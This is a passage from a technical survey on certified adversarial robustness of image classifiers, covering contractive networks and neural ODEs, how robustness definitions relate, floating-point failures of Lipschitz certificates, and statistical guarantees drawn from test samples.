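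Jafarpour and colleagues compared three of the conditions on MNIST, using networks with 100 neurons and averaging over five runs. The best accuracy was 97.72% with μ(W) ≤ 0.95, 97.62% with the monotone condition and 97.21% with ‖W‖ ≤ 0.95. Allowing more weight matrices seems to have helped slightly. A limit of 0.95 lets the state move up to 20 times as far as Φ's direct response to the input, so they also added the bound on L to the training loss. Even a small penalty reduced the bound by a factor of about 100.

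On CIFAR-10 they required μ(W) ≤ 0, which removes the amplification. These networks had better certified ℓ∞ robustness than a monotone network. That comparison favours their networks, because they had to convert the monotone network's ℓ2 bound to ℓ∞, which can loosen it by up to a factor of 55. But their networks also did better against a gradient attack, which needs no conversion.

The same L applies to every input, so it can be a loose bound for most of them. In *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks*, Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2022) combine L with interval-style bounds on the outputs that a given set of inputs can produce. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) uses randomised smoothing, which needs no bound on k.

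Gokhale and colleagues used their sharper inequality to build networks whose weights depend on the input and satisfy the inequality at every input. On CIFAR-10, a network with 134,000 parameters reached 78.27% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for a monotone network with 172,000. With data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), it reached 82.30%, about the same as a monotone network with 854,000 parameters. Some of the gain may come from the varying weights rather than the inequality. Because the weights vary, the network also has no guaranteed global Lipschitz constant, and the experiments did not measure certified radii.

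### Neural differential equations

A residual layer computes x + hf(x), which is one step of Euler's method for solving dx/dt = f(x) with step size h (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026, *Deep learning from a control vantage point*). A neural differential equation replaces the stack of residual layers with this equation. The input sets the starting state x(0), and the classifier computes its output from the state at some later time T.

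If the differential equation contracts at rate c, two starting states at distance d are at most e^(−cT)d apart at time T. If the layers before and after the equation have Lipschitz constants a and b, the whole classifier has a Lipschitz constant L ≤ a · b · e^(−cT), and its margin gives a robustness radius as usual. In ℓ2, the equation contracts at rate c exactly when its Jacobian J satisfies J + Jᵀ ⪯ −2cI at every state and time.

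Contraction is stronger than requiring perturbations to die out eventually. Consider

dx/dt = −x + 100y and dy/dt = −y.

Every solution tends to zero, but a perturbation of 1 in y changes x by 100te^(−t), which reaches about 37 at t = 1. A classifier that reads the state at t = 1 is therefore very sensitive to perturbations in y. In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) prefer contraction to asymptotic stability because of this kind of temporary growth.

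The guarantee applies to the exact equation, but a computer approximates its solution in finite steps. For example, although the equation dx/dt = −300x contracts quickly, one Euler step with h = 0.01 multiplies x by 1 − 3 = −2, so each step of the computed network doubles the distance between any two states.

### Why inputs of different classes do not merge

A contracting equation brings all states together over time, but Zakwan and colleagues' networks can still distinguish a 3 from a 7 because they stop the equation at a finite time. Two images that start 5 apart can still be up to 1.8 apart after the equation runs for time 1 at rate 1, and the final layer can separate them. Shrinking every distance by the same factor does not improve robustness, just as rescaling the logits does not. Contraction helps only if training makes distances shrink faster in directions that an adversary could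 use than in directions that separate the classes.

Equilibrium networks do not merge different inputs, because the input x stays in the equation throughout. Contraction removes the effect of the starting state z(0), but each x still has its own fixed point.

The equation can instead have several stable resting points, one or more for each class. Such an equation can't contract everywhere. For example, dx/dt = x − x³ has stable resting points at −1 and 1. Positive starting states go to 1 and negative ones go to −1, so 0.01 and −0.01 end up 2 apart. A perturbation that leaves the state on the same side of 0 eventually vanishes, but this doesn't increase the robust radius, because the decision boundary is at 0 before and after the equation runs. An input of 0.5 has a radius of 0.5 either way.

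In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2021) place a differential equation near the end of a network and add penalties that push each image's features close to a stable equilibrium. The features of a slightly perturbed image should then settle at the same equilibrium as those of the original. This works only if the perturbed features start in the region that converges to that equilibrium, and the layers before the equation may turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the features. Stable equilibria therefore don't guarantee a robust radius in the input space unless we also bound how much those layers can amplify a change.

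### Contractive networks under attack

In 2022, Zakwan and colleagues proposed networks that contract by design, based on Hamiltonian equations from physics. This design was hard to extend to convolutional networks, so in 2025 they used a penalty on the convolution filters instead. They tested the resulting networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss and then returns it to the allowed ball. The table shows average accuracy over ten training runs, with attack radii in ℓ∞.

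| Test images | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, contractive | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98% | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 45% | 79% | 47% | 72% |
| PGD, radius 0.01 | 91% | 95% | 62% | 71% |
| PGD, radius 0.02 | 63% | 86% | 29% | 47% |
| PGD, radius 0.03 | 36% | 66% | 11% | 26% |

The penalty clearly helped, without reducing accuracy on unchanged images. But 66% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.03 is weak in absolute terms, because 0.03 is small for MNIST. The model that Tramèr and colleagues examined had a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4.

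It is also unclear how much of the gain came from contraction. The equation ran for a time of only 0.1 with the rate parameter set to 2. The matrix condition behind the penalty applies this rate to the squared distance, so the distance itself needs to shrink at a rate of only 1, or about 10% over that time. The layers before and after the equation had no such constraint. Changing the rate parameter from 0.1 to 15 made little difference to accuracy, which is surprising if contraction caused the gain. The penalty may have helped mainly by stopping the ordinary network from amplifying perturbations.

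PGD can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) built a neural differential equation and proved it stable. If we ignore the activation and a small damping term, the equation only rotates the state, so distances stay the same. They replaced the first layer of a residual network with this equation and trained the network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 62.35% under a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, and 91.57% on unchanged images. A comparable network trained with TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, reached 45.24% and 76.29% respectively.

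Huang and colleagues then investigated why their networks had seemed so robust. The networks used adaptive solvers, which choose the length of each step to keep an estimated error within a tolerance. When the tolerance is large, the gradient computed through the solver does not accurately reflect how the loss changes, so PGD moves the image in unhelpful directions. This problem did not affect the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose gradients are more reliable, or SPSA, which uses no gradients and estimates a direction by comparing the loss at nearby inputs. Huang and colleagues concluded that the apparent robustness came mainly from the uninformative gradients.

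Their stability theorem is still correct and is consistent with this. It guarantees that for every tolerance on the state there is some radius within which the input may move, but it gives no useful value for that radius.

Zakwan and colleagues checked their networks for the same problem by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and testing the contractive ones on them. At a radius of 0.03 on MNIST, accuracy was 89.3% on these transferred examples and 64.9% under direct attack. If the contractive networks' gradients were useless, the direct attack should have done no better than the transferred one. This shows only that the gradients carry some information, and a gradient-free attack might still lower accuracy below 64.9%. The networks were trained with fixed Euler steps, so the adaptive-solver explanation probably doesn't apply.

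## Which definitions imply which

Some of these definitions constrain labels and others constrain distances between outputs. They also differ in how many inputs the same radius or constant must hold for. In the table, S is a set of inputs such as a test set, f gives labels and F gives logits.

| Definition | Quantifiers in order | Held fixed | Constrains | What a certificate would state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
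| Pointwise | for every x in S there exists ε > 0 such that, for every x′ within ε of x, f(x′) = f(x) | one input at a time | labels | No change of up to 0.7 alters this image's label |
| Uniform over S | there exists ε > 0 such that, for every x in S and every x′ within ε of x, f(x′) = f(x) | S and ε | labels | No change of up to 0.5 alters the label of any image in S |
| Global, literal | there exists ε > 0 such that, for every x and every x′ within ε of x, f(x′) = f(x) | the input space and ε | labels | No two inputs within 0.5 of each other have different labels |
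| Global with abstention | as above, but f(x) or f(x′) may also be ⊥ | the input space and ε | named classes | No two inputs within 0.5 of each other get different named classes |
| Lipschitz | there exists L such that, for every x and x′, ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ | the input space and L | distances | The logits move at most 15 times as far as the input |
| Contraction | as above, with some k < 1 in place of L | the input space and k | distances | The logits move at most 0.9 times as far as the input |

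### From a Lipschitz bound to a radius at each point

Suppose the logits have an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, and every point of S has a margin of at least m₀ > 0. Then f is uniformly robust over S at any

ε < m₀ / (√2 · L).

To prove this, take any x in S and any x′ within ε of it. By the argument in the first section, the predicted class still leads every rival at x′ by at least m₀ − √2 · L · ε, which is positive. Since ε does not depend on x, the same radius works for all of S. With m₀ = 1 and L = 5, for example, any ε below 0.14 works.

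Uniform robustness over S at radius ε implies that every point of S has a pointwise radius of at least ε. Literal global robustness implies uniform robustness over any S, because it applies the same condition to every input.

The proof requires a positive lower bound on the margins. Without one, uniform robustness can fail, as it does for the points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on from the section on uniform robustness. With the score s(x) = x, every point has a positive margin and a positive pointwise radius, but no single positive radius works for all of them.

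A Lipschitz bound alone guarantees no radius, since rescaling the logits can make L as small as we like. A margin alone doesn't guarantee a useful radius either. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and a loss near zero at a point where its local Lipschitz constant is also arbitrarily large. For example, if the difference between two logits is s(x) = 1000x, it equals 10 at x = 0.01. The classifier is 99.995% confident there, but lowering x by slightly more than 0.01 changes the label.

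The proof compares x only with nearby inputs, so it needs a bound only for pairs that include x. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses such a bound to combine the two kinds of definition. Suppose a change to x moves its features in an embedding network by at most L times the size of the change, and a classifier applied to those features keeps its label within a distance r of them. The combined classifier then keeps its label within r/L of x. With r = 3 and L = 10, the input radius is 0.3.

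### The same implication under rounding

The proof assumes exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network computed with rounding is not a Lipschitz function. Rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so no finite Lipschitz constant L holds for every pair.

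Lipschitz certificates are not always conservative enough to absorb such small errors. Murray tested the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which does its own calculations exactly. By searching near decision boundaries, he found false certificates for all three of their networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the networks' standard radii, a search around ordinary test images found none.

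Murray then altered the MNIST network's weights by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. These changes almost entirely cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of them. The same attack on the CIFAR-10 network refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

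His remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network but requires the margin to exceed the largest change that the Lipschitz bound allows plus a bound on the rounding errors that holds at every input in the ball. This restores the implication for networks as computers run them. Most of his networks lose few certificates as a result, with CIFAR-10 the main exception.

### A partial converse for the Lipschitz bound

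A classifier can be uniformly robust even if its logits have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, a classifier could label inputs by the sign of a score s(x), where s(x) = √x for x ≥ 0 and s(x) = −√|x| for x < 0. The data points −1 and 1 are robust at every ε below 1. But the slope of s is 50 at x = 0.0001 and 5,000 at x = 0.00000001, and it grows without bound as x approaches 0, so s has no finite Lipschitz constant.

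The labels don't require such a steep score, since s(x) = x gives the same ones with L = 1. In general, we can use the signed distance, which is the distance to the nearest input with the other label, counted as positive for one class and negative for the other. If the input space is a box, this score is 1-Lipschitz:

- For two inputs with the same label, the distance to the other class can't change by more than the distance between them.
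- For two inputs a and b with different labels, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point z. Their distances to the other class add up to at most ‖a − z‖ + ‖z − b‖ = ‖a − b‖.

With a single score s, the certified radius is |s(x)|/L. When s is the signed distance to the decision boundary, this equals the pointwise radius. A two-class classifier that is uniformly robust over S therefore has a score, the signed distance, with L = 1 and a minimum margin on S, even if its own score has neither.

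Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, prove a similar result when each class forms a closed set, as when the data lie in separate clusters. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to match the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, whose edges are nearly fractal. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that any boundary a Lipschitz function can produce has an implementation with tight Lipschitz certificates. Von Berg and colleagues use the signed distance because it depends only on labels and so exists even for classifiers with discontinuous scores.

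These results show that a good score exists, but they don't make it easy to find. Evaluating the signed distance for a trained network requires computing the network's exact pointwise radius, the hard problem that Lipschitz certificates were meant to avoid.

### Lipschitz conditions on the labels themselves

We can also apply the Lipschitz condition directly to labels if we define the distance between two labels as 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ. If f is globally robust at ε, its labels can differ only when the inputs are more than ε apart, so f is Lipschitz with constant 1/ε. Conversely, if f is Lipschitz with constant L > 0, two inputs closer than 1/L must have the same label. Literal global robustness is therefore a Lipschitz condition on labels, so both rule out every non-constant classifier on a connected input space.

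*Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) proves that a Lipschitz constant of zero is equivalent to global robustness at every radius, and in general strictly stronger than global robustness at one radius. For example, suppose every possible input lies either between 0 and 1, where the label is always "negative", or between 3 and 4, where it is always "positive". This classifier is globally robust at ε = 1 but not at ε = 2, and its labels have a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, not zero.

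### One classifier under every definition

Suppose a classifier has the score s(x) = x and labels a point "positive" if its score is 0 or above and "negative" if it is below 0. The data points are −2, −0.5, 1 and 3, all correctly labeled.

| Definition | Result |
|---|---|
| Pointwise | Radii of 2, 0.5, 1 and 3 |
| Average distance to the boundary | 1.625 |
| Uniform | Holds at every ε below 0.5, but not at 0.5 |
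| Share of points robust at ε = 0.75 | Three of four |
| Literal global | Fails at every ε |
| Global with abstention at ε = 0.75 | Holds, with answers at all four points |
| Global for confidence above 0.75, at ε = 0.75 | Holds, but covers only −2 and 3 |
| Lipschitz | L = 1, with certified radii of 2, 0.5, 1 and 3 |
| Contraction | Fails, but s(x) = x/2 passes with the same labels |

The uniform radius must be less than 0.5 because moving −0.5 by 0.5 reaches 0, where the label is "positive". This one point determines the result for the whole dataset, and without it every ε below 1 would work. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) objects to worst-case measures because they depend heavily on whether a dataset happens to include a hard example.

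Literal global robustness fails around 0. At ε = 0.001, for example, −0.0005 and 0.0005 have different labels. No data points are near this pair.

At ε = 0.75, the point −0.5 fails the uniform test but causes no problem for the abstaining model, because the two definitions guarantee different things. That model abstains between −0.375 and 0.375. An adversary who moves −0.5 by 0.75 reaches only 0.25, so the answer changes from "negative" to an abstention but never to "positive".

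Suppose the score instead has a slope of 50 far from the boundary, beyond x = 5. Every label and pointwise radius stays the same, but the smallest valid Lipschitz constant rises from 1 to 50.

| Input | True radius | Certificate with L = 1 | Global certificate with L = 50 | Best local certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
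| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.06 | 2 |

At x = 1 the certificate falls to 0.02, although the true radius is still 1. The global constant now certifies a uniform radius of only 0.01 over the dataset. At ε = 0.75, the abstaining model names a class only when the score is above 18.75 or below −18.75, so it abstains at all four points.

Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. In this example, the classifier is as robust as before, but this method can no longer prove most of that robustness. Conversely, a linear classifier is easy to certify exactly, but its robustness radii may be tiny.

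A local bound, like the one in the section on contraction, recovers most of the loss. The ball of radius 4 around x = 1 extends only to 5, so the slope is 1 throughout it and the certificate is again 1. At x = 3, any ball with a radius above 2 includes part of the steep region, so the local certificate stops at 2. The true radius is 3, even though the steep region lies on the side away from the boundary.

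### Four definitions compared on trained networks

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares definitions by training networks to satisfy them and then checking the trained networks with a verifier. Each definition requires a condition to hold for every x within ε of a single data point x̂.

| Name | Condition |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The true class has the highest score at x |
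| Strong classification robustness | The true class has a score of at least η at x |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ |

Here f gives the vector of scores, not the label. Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because x is never more than ε from x̂. The converse fails because standard robustness doesn't limit how abruptly the output changes. For example, √|x| stays within 0.32 of its value at 0 for all inputs up to 0.1 away. But moving x from 0 to 0.0001 changes the output by 0.01, 100 times the change in the input.

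Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is above one half, since no other class can then have a higher probability. The converse is false. For example, if the true class has a probability of 40% and two other classes have 30% each, the classification is correct but the true class's probability is below η.

The standard and classification definitions don't imply each other. Casadio and colleagues give the example of an image that a network labels "7" with 51% confidence. A perturbation that lowers this to 49% and makes "9" the top label changes the classification but barely changes the output. If a perturbation raises the confidence to 91% instead, the output changes a lot but the label stays the same.

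As with the ℓ∞ certificate in the first section, standard robustness with an ℓ∞ tolerance of δ preserves the label whenever the margin at x̂ exceeds 2δ.

The experiment used networks with 30 hidden ReLUs on Fashion-MNIST and on ten classes of German traffic signs. A baseline network was trained normally, and the others were trained with an added penalty for violating one of the definitions. The settings were ε = 0.1, δ = 10, L = 10 and η = 0.52, with ℓ∞ distances. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images for which the verifier Marabou proved each property.

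| Dataset and property | Baseline | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST: standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST: Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs: classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Traffic signs: standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
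| Traffic signs: Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the network trained for Lipschitz robustness kept its outputs within the tolerance on every image, but Marabou could show that the correct label was safe on only 34%. With δ = 10, the tolerance guarantees the label only for margins above 20, so any correctly labelled image whose label could change must have had a margin of at most 20. Some of the other failures were misclassified images, since classification robustness requires the true label. A larger network with the same training had an accuracy of 86.6%, so misclassification probably accounts for only about 13 of the 66 percentage points between the two results. The gap was wider on traffic signs, at 97% against 4.5%.

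The zeros for Lipschitz robustness are not directly comparable with the 100%, because the Lipschitz test was stricter. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness would imply standard robustness at δ = 1, a tenth of the tolerance Casadio and colleagues tested. A network whose outputs move 50 times as far as its input fails the Lipschitz condition, but its outputs move by only 5 at the edge of the ball, so it passes the standard one. The solver may also have contributed to the zeros, since Casadio and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz robustness is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou.

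They conclude that training for a stronger property helps a verifier prove a weaker one. The results for standard robustness support this, since Lipschitz training did better than training for standard robustness. But training for strong classification robustness hardly helped with classification robustness. This may be because the networks produced scores between −100 and 100 instead of probabilities. A true class with a score of 0.6 then meets the threshold η = 0.52 even if a rival class has a score of 50, so strong classification robustness no longer implies classification robustness.

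Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification definitions where possible, because their requirements conflict when data points lie close to a true boundary. This is a real problem, but their own figures show that the alternative has one too. Knowing that the scores moved by at most 10 is of little use to someone who acts on the label. Izza and Marques-Silva object to output tolerances for the same reason, since a small difference in values can still change the class. Casadio and colleagues also concede that Lipschitz robustness is the hardest of the four definitions to interpret. It is unclear what a ratio between pixel changes and score changes should mean to a user.

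Output bounds make more sense when the output is the quantity of interest. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, trained a controller that steers a gliding drone by shifting its centre of mass. The output is a single number, so there is no label to preserve. They required the output to move at most 0.3 times as far as the input when the drone was close to its intended path. With ordinary training, attacks violated this condition in every test. With the best added penalty, the condition held under attack in 93.75% of tests, though the controller's average error was about six times larger. They didn't run a verifier on these networks, so the figure is only an upper bound on how often the condition holds.

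## Whether guarantees on a dataset reach unseen inputs

A certificate for every image in a test set does not directly cover the next image a user submits. Defenders of dataset guarantees reply that a test set is a sample, so we can use it to estimate how often the guarantee would hold across the population it came from. Defenders of global guarantees, such as Izza and Marques-Silva, answer that inputs can come from outside that population if an attacker chooses them or the environment changes. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, add that people usually choose the inputs to certify ad hoc, because they have no principled way to decide which ones matter.

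A certificate already covers every change of up to ε to a test image, so the dispute is about which image the adversary starts from.

### What 1,000 certified points show

Suppose we draw 1,000 points independently from a population and certify all of them at ε. If a share q of the population would fail certification, the chance that all 1,000 points pass is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when q is about 0.003. So with 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of the population would fail. For n points without a failure, this upper bound is about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one input in a billion would fail, we would need about three billion points.

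We don't have to fix ε in advance. If r is the smallest radius among the 1,000 points, the same calculation shows that at most about 0.3% of the population has a radius below r.

The method also works when some points fail. The verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues gave their MNIST network a certified accuracy of 95.40% on 10,000 test images. If those images are independent draws, the certified accuracy for the population is between about 95.0% and 95.8%, with 95% confidence. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses a simpler bound, Hoeffding's inequality, to extend guarantees against random perturbations from a sample to the population. For 95% confidence with m points, it subtracts √(ln 40/(2m)) from the certified share of the sample. If all 1,000 points in a sample are certified, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only 95.7% for the population,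 while the exact calculation guarantees 99.7%.

Both calculations need certificates. If 1,000 points merely survive an attack, we can conclude that this attack would break at most about 0.3% of the population, but a stronger attack might break more. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that ranking models by their accuracy under attack can even put them in the wrong order.

### What breaks the assumptions

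The 0.3% limit assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test points. If the two distributions differ by a total variation distance of Λ, the limit rises to 0.3% + Λ. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. A distance of 5% would therefore allow up to 5.3% of inputs to fail.

Even without a distribution shift, the failures may all fall in one rare class, and an attacker who can choose the starting image can look for them. If 0.3% of images fail, finding one by drawing at random from the same population takes about 330 tries on average. A low failure rate therefore protects users much less against an attacker who selects the inputs than against chance failures. This is the best argument for global guarantees, but *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021)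 explains that most certifiers remain local because useful global properties of complex networks are hard to find.

The points must also be independent. A thousand frames from ten videos may contain little more information than ten independent points, and observing no failures in ten points gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 26% on the failure rate.

Finally, the points must not have been used to train or choose the model. If we test 100 models on the same 1,000 points and keep one that passes, it may have passed by luck. At 95% confidence, the limit that holds for all 100 models at once is 0.76%, compared with 0.3% for a single model. Choosing the population after seeing results causes a similar problem. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which applies statistical tests to compiled neural networks, requires newly drawn points in that case.

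### The gap between training and test points

Training points violate the last assumption most severely. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the robust generalisation gap as robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set.

A classifier can be much less robust on unseen inputs than on its training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost every training image correctly under attack. Its accuracy under attack was about 50 percentage points lower on test images, at 47%. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness. On MNIST, the same approach reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with only a small gap between training and test images.

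Longer training can widen the gap between robustness on training images and robustness on unseen ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes this "robust overfitting" on CIFAR-10, where robust error on training images keeps falling after performance on test images has started to get worse. The effect is fairly mild at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and more severe at larger radii, up to the commonly used 8/255.

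Memorisation seems to explain part of the gap between robustness on training data and robustness on unseen inputs. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) identified a set of training images that a network could not learn in a way that generalised, and shuffled their labels. After adversarial training, the network still had nearly 100% robust accuracy on those images, measured against the shuffled labels. Its robust accuracy on test images changed during training in the same way as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images harmed robust test accuracy much more.

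These results are a good reason to distrust robustness measured on training points, but they don't undermine inference from held-out points. The CIFAR-10 network's 47% is still an estimate of how well the network would do against the same attack on new images from the same source.

Robust accuracy can fall further when the inputs come from a different source, such as new classes. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) adapted a vision-language model to some classes and tested it on others, using PGD attacks with a radius of 4/255. Averaged over 11 datasets, robust accuracy was 27.48% on the classes used for adaptation and 15.65% on new ones. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 60.04% to 38.98%, so a large part of the loss came from the new classes being harder to recognise even without an attack.

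### How much data robust learning needs

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need much more data than ordinary learning, even in a simple problem. Their problem has two classes, which are clouds of points in d dimensions centred at θ and −θ, where each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size. Each coordinate of a data point has random noise with a standard deviation of d^(1/4), up to a small constant factor.

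One labelled example is enough to train a linear classifier to 1% error. The classifier's weights are yx, where x is the example and y is its label, either 1 or −1. Noise in the example makes each weight wrong by about d^(1/4), where d is the input dimension, but these errors mostly cancel when the classifier is applied to a new point.

An adversary can make the errors add up instead. Changing every coordinate by ε can move the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about ε · d · d^(1/4). A typical score is about d, so the attack succeeds once ε exceeds roughly d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the learner needs about ε²√d examples to resist the attack.

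No learning method can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is near 50%, which a constant classifier also achieves. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with √d, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

The need for extra data depends on the distribution. Suppose every coordinate is −1 or 1 before the attack. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs no extra data. Linear classifiers without rounding still need it. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, which may be why the gap there is small. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that, in later theory too, bounds on robust generalisation necessarily depend on the dimension unless the data has additional structure.

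*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) proves more generally that a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning, as it is for ordinary learning. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For some families, though, robust learning can be guaranteed only if the learner is allowed to return a classifier from outside the family. The usual approach of choosing the member with the fewest robust errors on the training data therefore has no guarantee for those families, though this doesn't show that the approach fails on real images.

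The Wasserstein bounds in *Concave Certificates* can also apply to unseen inputs if the Wasserstein distance they allow is large enough to include the true distribution. But with N data points in n dimensions, the distance needed shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/n). In 784 dimensions, increasing N from 1 to 60,000 reduces it by 1.4%.

### Guarantees for likely inputs

Some definitions cover the whole input distribution without requiring every input to pass. Mangal and colleagues consider two inputs x and x′ drawn from the distribution and require

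Pr[ ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖ given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − η.

For example, with ε = 0.1, k = 10 and η = 0.01, at least 99% of likely input pairs no more than 0.1 apart must have outputs that differ by at most ten times as much as the inputs. Mangal and colleagues consider local robustness too weak because it covers only the chosen inputs, and global robustness too strong because it includes pairs that would never occur. They intend their definition only for settings without an attacker.

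Their proposed algorithm first finds regions that contain every pair violating the bound. It then samples within those regions and weights the results by how likely each pair is. They had not yet tested it. Images would be difficult because two randomly drawn digits are almost never within 0.1 of each other in ℓ∞, so the condition depends on extremely rare pairs.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, keep the worst case around each input but allow a small share of inputs to fail. Their method draws a random sample and measures each input's radius and confidence. For any confidence threshold τ, it then takes the smallest radius r among the sampled inputs with a confidence of at least τ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample,

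Pr[ ρ(X) < r given that conf(X) ≥ τ ] < η/p,

for every τ low enough that the sample shows at least a share p of inputs reaching it.

Guaranteeing that at most 1% of sufficiently confident inputs have a radius below r takes 989,534 sampled inputs, with η = 0.0001, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. Allowing 5%, with η = 0.0025 and p = 0.05, takes 31,635. For a single radius and threshold fixed in advance, about 53,000 inputs would be enough for the 1% guarantee. The additional samples are needed to make the guarantee hold for all radii and thresholds at once. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the architecture, because the method reduces each input to two numbers.

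The guarantee is "global" only in the sense that it covers the whole distribution, so unlikely inputs may still fail. It is also sensitive to distribution shift. If the total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions is Λ, the limit becomes (η + Λ)/(p − Λ). In the stricter setting, a shift of 0.1% raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a shift of 0.5% makes the guarantee useless.

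Blohm and colleagues checked the guarantee on held-out test images in 230 runs on 40 networks, and 211 runs were consistent with it. They created the large samples by adding Gaussian noise to validation images, so these were not independent draws from the real distribution. In 150 runs they measured the radius with PGD, so those runs concern only the distance at which that attack succeeds; 133 were consistent. In the other 80 they used a verifier that gives sound lower bounds, and 78 were consistent. However, those 80 runs covered only MNIST and allowed a failure rate of 5% instead of 1%.

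*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also uses sampling, but describes the meaningful inputs with a probabilistic program. The result then depends on how well the program represents real inputs.

### Random and adversarial perturbations

*Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* bounds the probability that a random perturbation changes the label of a random input. This bound may suit a system that faces only sensor noise, but it can be badly misleading when an attacker chooses the perturbation.

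Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. For each image on which an attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from an ℓ2 ball several times as large as the attack and recorded whether any changed the label. The first two columns give medians over networks that each distinguish two classes.

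| Test images | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.80% | 99.4% | 70.8% |
| Vulnerable to the attack | 89.96% | 53.01% | 94.2% |
| Of these, changed by noise up to 2 times as large | 0.17% | 0.09% | not tested |
| Up to 5 times as large | 2.57% | 13.35% | not tested |
| Up to 10 times as large | 40.57% | 57.43% | 2.5% |

On CIFAR-10, nearly nine in ten images had a nearby adversarial example. But for more than 97% of those images, none of 2,000 random perturbations changed the label, even at up to five times the size of the adversarial perturbation.

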